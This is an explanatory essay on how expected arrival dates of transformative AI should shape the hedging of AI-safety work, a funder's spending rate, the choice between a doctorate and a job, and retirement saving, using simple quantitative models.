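If transformative AI comes early, few people will have prepared for it, so each of them matters more. They can also make specific plans, because they know the companies, officials and technology involved. Ord expects that if it came in 2028, the American president and the leading AI companies would probably be the same as today. By 2035 the companies, officials and technology could all have changed. Nine years before Ord wrote, nobody had built a large language model.

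If transformative AI arrives late, slow investments have time to grow. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) says that the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work on AI risk, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. By then, students would have become experts, and candidates for minor offices could have reached important ones. But governments and other funders would also have had time to act, so the movement's own contribution might matter less.

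The note, which describes itself as rough, also considers how well the future would go if an AI takeover were prevented, which most discussions leave out. Preventing takeover is worth more if that future is better. The note's two sets of estimates put the future's value 29% and 54% higher if AI fully automates AI research by 2035 than if it does so by 2027. A researcher who could reduce the risk of takeover twice as much in the 2027 case would therefore have only 1.3 to 1.55 times as much leverage there.

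These figures are uncertain. The two estimators put the chance that people with good enough values would hold power in the 2027 case at 57% and 16%, and they concede that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. The method is more useful than the numbers, and Forethought also uses it to give different groups different advice. It suggests that researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably concentrate on early arrival, while funders should think more about 2035, because it would be hard to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars by 2027.

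### Ord's advice and his critics

In the March Forethought essay, Ord recommends that governments, civil society and academics hedge more against early arrival. He thinks specialists in AI risk already hedge strongly against it and may even be betting on it, but he isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything they are working on.

The two halves of this advice are consistent because the 43% applies to a whole group, so no member has to divide her own time between early and late arrival. Suppose 60 of 100 specialists are already preparing for early arrival. The next 40 recruits should all prepare for late arrival, which would bring the early share down to 43%. In a ministry where only five of 100 officials are preparing for early arrival, the next 66 recruits should all do the same, which would bring the early share up to 43%.

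Ord's example of slow work is the five-year book project, which keeps 80% of its value under his forecast. He almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his earlier book about the largest risks to humanity, because he feared AGI was too close. Many people who now work on those risks have told him it inspired them. He later decided there was no time for another book, but now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. Even after the 20% loss, a new book is better than a project with immediate results if the book would be worth more than 1.25 times as much without the loss. If the chance of AGI arriving within five years were 50%, the book would have to be worth more than twice as much.

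Work on AI safety is also likely to be more neglected now than later, which favours quick projects. If that tripled the value of immediate work, the book would need to be worth 3.75 times what the quick project would be worth without that boost. Ord notes that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that a best option that takes five to ten years would remain the best about half the time.

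His other examples are also successes. Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities, has more than 10,000 members. Many new organisations and books achieve almost nothing, and anyone estimating the value of a slow project has to average over those too.

The most thorough objection to the essay came from a reader who thought most people should focus on early arrival. The reader gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and argued that early arrival is riskier, more neglected and easier to plan for. The reader also expected work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI came late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI came early.

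This last point can change the answer a lot. Suppose early work keeps a fraction t of its value in the late case, while late work is useless in the early one. The best early share is then the original 43% divided by 1 − t, capped at 100%. The share rises to 54% if t is 20% and to 86% if t is 50%. A testing team would probably keep much of its value in the late case, but a plan written around one company's current model would not.

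Another reader doubted that early work is so harmless. AI companies have used the belief that AGI is coming soon to justify building it themselves, which does damage if there is more time. If early work did enough harm to make t equal −20%, the share would fall to 36%. A third reader thought specialists were hedging badly, whatever the share, because they did too much research on making AI safe and too little to delay its arrival. In much of their research on other problems, specialists also assumed there would be years to use the results. This criticism is compatible with Ord's advice, since a group can devote the right share of its effort to early arrival and still choose the wrong projects.

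### How fast a funder should spend

A foundation has to decide when to spend as well as what to spend on. Money it invests will grow, but may come too late. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled this choice for a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. In its simplest form, the model has three parts:

change in money = rM − x

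change in research = x^η

chance of success if AGI arrives now = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(R − R₀)))

M is the funder's money, r is its growth rate, and x is the amount spent each year. R is the accumulated safety research, and η controls how quickly returns diminish. The last formula gives an S-shaped curve, on which extra research helps little at first, then a great deal, then little again. The curve's steepness is set by l, and R₀ is the amount of research that gives an even chance of success. The funder chooses the spending plan with the highest average chance of success, weighting each year by the probability that AGI arrives in it.

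The full model adds spending on influence over AI developers and a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes. Cook and Corlouer set η at 0.3 for research, so doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more progress. They found that the funder should spend, on average, these shares of its money each year between 2022 and 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
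|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

Actual spending was at most 3% a year. An earlier median arrival date for AGI always calls for faster spending, and the effect is largest when safety is hard. A funder who expects AGI soon has to try to reach the steep part of the curve at once, while one with decades to wait can let the money grow first. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best plan raised the chance of success by 39% (in relative terms) when safety was of medium difficulty and the median was 2030, but by only 1.6% when safety was hard and the median was 2050.

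In the model, a warning shortly before AGI arrives greatly improves the funder's prospects. With such a warning, the best plan is to spend somewhat faster before it comes, even though the warning might seem a reason to save money for the final months.

The result that funders were spending too slowly is more reliable than the percentages. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". More than half of the wealth behind the estimates belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the next month. The model assumes money was growing by 20% a year, but without his fortune the same figures give about 6%. Slower growth lowers the best rate of spending, but it still exceeded the actual rate in the tests Cook and Corlouer ran.

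*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* describes its model's biggest weakness as its poor treatment of research funded by others, which matters most if AGI is far away. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, so it can't be used to value a campaign for a pause. In the paper's forum discussion, a reader thought the 2% discount was much too high and was puzzled that a second version of the model put the greatest effort after the single most likely arrival date. That timing can make sense if resources grow faster than the yearly chance of arrival falls, but the plan would be uncomfortable to follow.

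*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model and also finds that funders should spend faster if they expect AGI sooner. In this model, money left over when AGI arrives still has value, which rises with the logarithm of the amount. This suggests that the funder in the previous model doesn't spend quickly only because that model gives money no value after AGI arrives.

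### A doctorate or a job

Someone deciding whether to take a doctorate before working on AI safety faces the same trade-off. Suppose she could start a 40-year career now or spend the first five years on a doctorate, achieving nothing until she finishes. Her work counts only until transformative AI arrives. If the chance of arrival within five years is 20%, and the yearly chance stays constant, starting now gives her an expected 4.5 useful years in the first five and 14.2 in the other 35. The doctorate therefore has to make her later work 4.5/14.2, or 32%, more valuable to make up for the lost time.

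| Chance of arrival within five years | Increase in the value of later work needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 101% |

If work in the next five years is worth three times as much as later work because so few people are doing it, the 32% becomes 95%. A doctorate can easily meet the 32% threshold, for instance if it is the only way into a research job, but 95% is hard to meet. Real doctorates waste less time than the one in this example, since students can publish safety research along the way and leave if the evidence changes.

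Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said in a May 2026 interview with the organisation's Qureshi that people can often move into work on AI risk within a few months. Organisations in the field are short of managers, accountants and people who can explain the subject to the public. Todd advises taking a short course, asking employers what they lack, and producing a piece of work to show them.

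Todd discusses career plans for three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and doesn't think everyone needs to bet on the earliest. A senior official has influence now that a new graduate may not have for 15 years. One person's effort is too small to run into diminishing returns, so she can plan for a single scenario. If the chance of early arrival is 20%, she should plan for it if her work would achieve more than four times as much in that case as it would if AGI arrived later. That may well be true of the official but is less likely for the graduate.

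### Saving for retirement

Elon Musk told a podcast audience in January 2026 not to worry about saving for retirement. Market Realist's *Elon Musk says people shouldn't save up for retirement* (2026) reports that he expects AI to produce such abundance that money becomes worthless. Savings would also be useless if AI killed everyone. But if AI took people's jobs and governments didn't share the proceeds, savings could be most of what a household had to live on.

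AI could also disappoint. Advisor Perspectives (2026) describes a future in which the data centres don't pay off, share prices fall for years, and governments collect less tax to pay for pensions. People would then need their savings more than usual.

A rule of thumb in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* is to multiply normal saving by the probability that transformative AI will not have arrived by retirement. Someone who would normally save 15% of her income and sees a 40% chance that it will not have arrived by then would save 6%. The post suggests saving somewhat more than this, and makes exceptions for people whose jobs AI may soon take and those whose employers match their contributions.

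The rule treats savings as worthless in every future with transformative AI. To drop that assumption, let q be the average importance of savings across all futures, compared with a world without transformative AI. If the benefit of money is logarithmic, both now and in retirement, the best share of income to save, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = (15/85) × q

Suppose she also sees a 30% chance that AI makes savings worthless and a 30% chance that it replaces her wages. If savings matter k times as much as usual in the last case, q is 0.4 + 0.3k.

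| Importance of savings if AI replaces wages (k) | Best share of income to save |
|---|---|
| none | 7% |
| same as usual | 11% |
| twice as much | 15% |
| three times as much | 19% |

When savings matter twice as much, the two effects of AI cancel out and she should save what she would have saved anyway. The percentages are invented, but the example shows that a high chance of transformative AI is not enough to justify saving less. She would also have to believe that abundance or extinction is considerably more likely than a future in which she loses her wages to AI and has to live on what she owns.

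Overestimating abundance is also the more dangerous mistake, because a person who saves nothing may be poor in old age, while one who saves too much gives up some comforts. Fortune (2026) cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had enough set aside for three months' expenses. The others have good reason to build such a reserve whatever they think about 2050, because they could lose their jobs next year with or without transformative AI.
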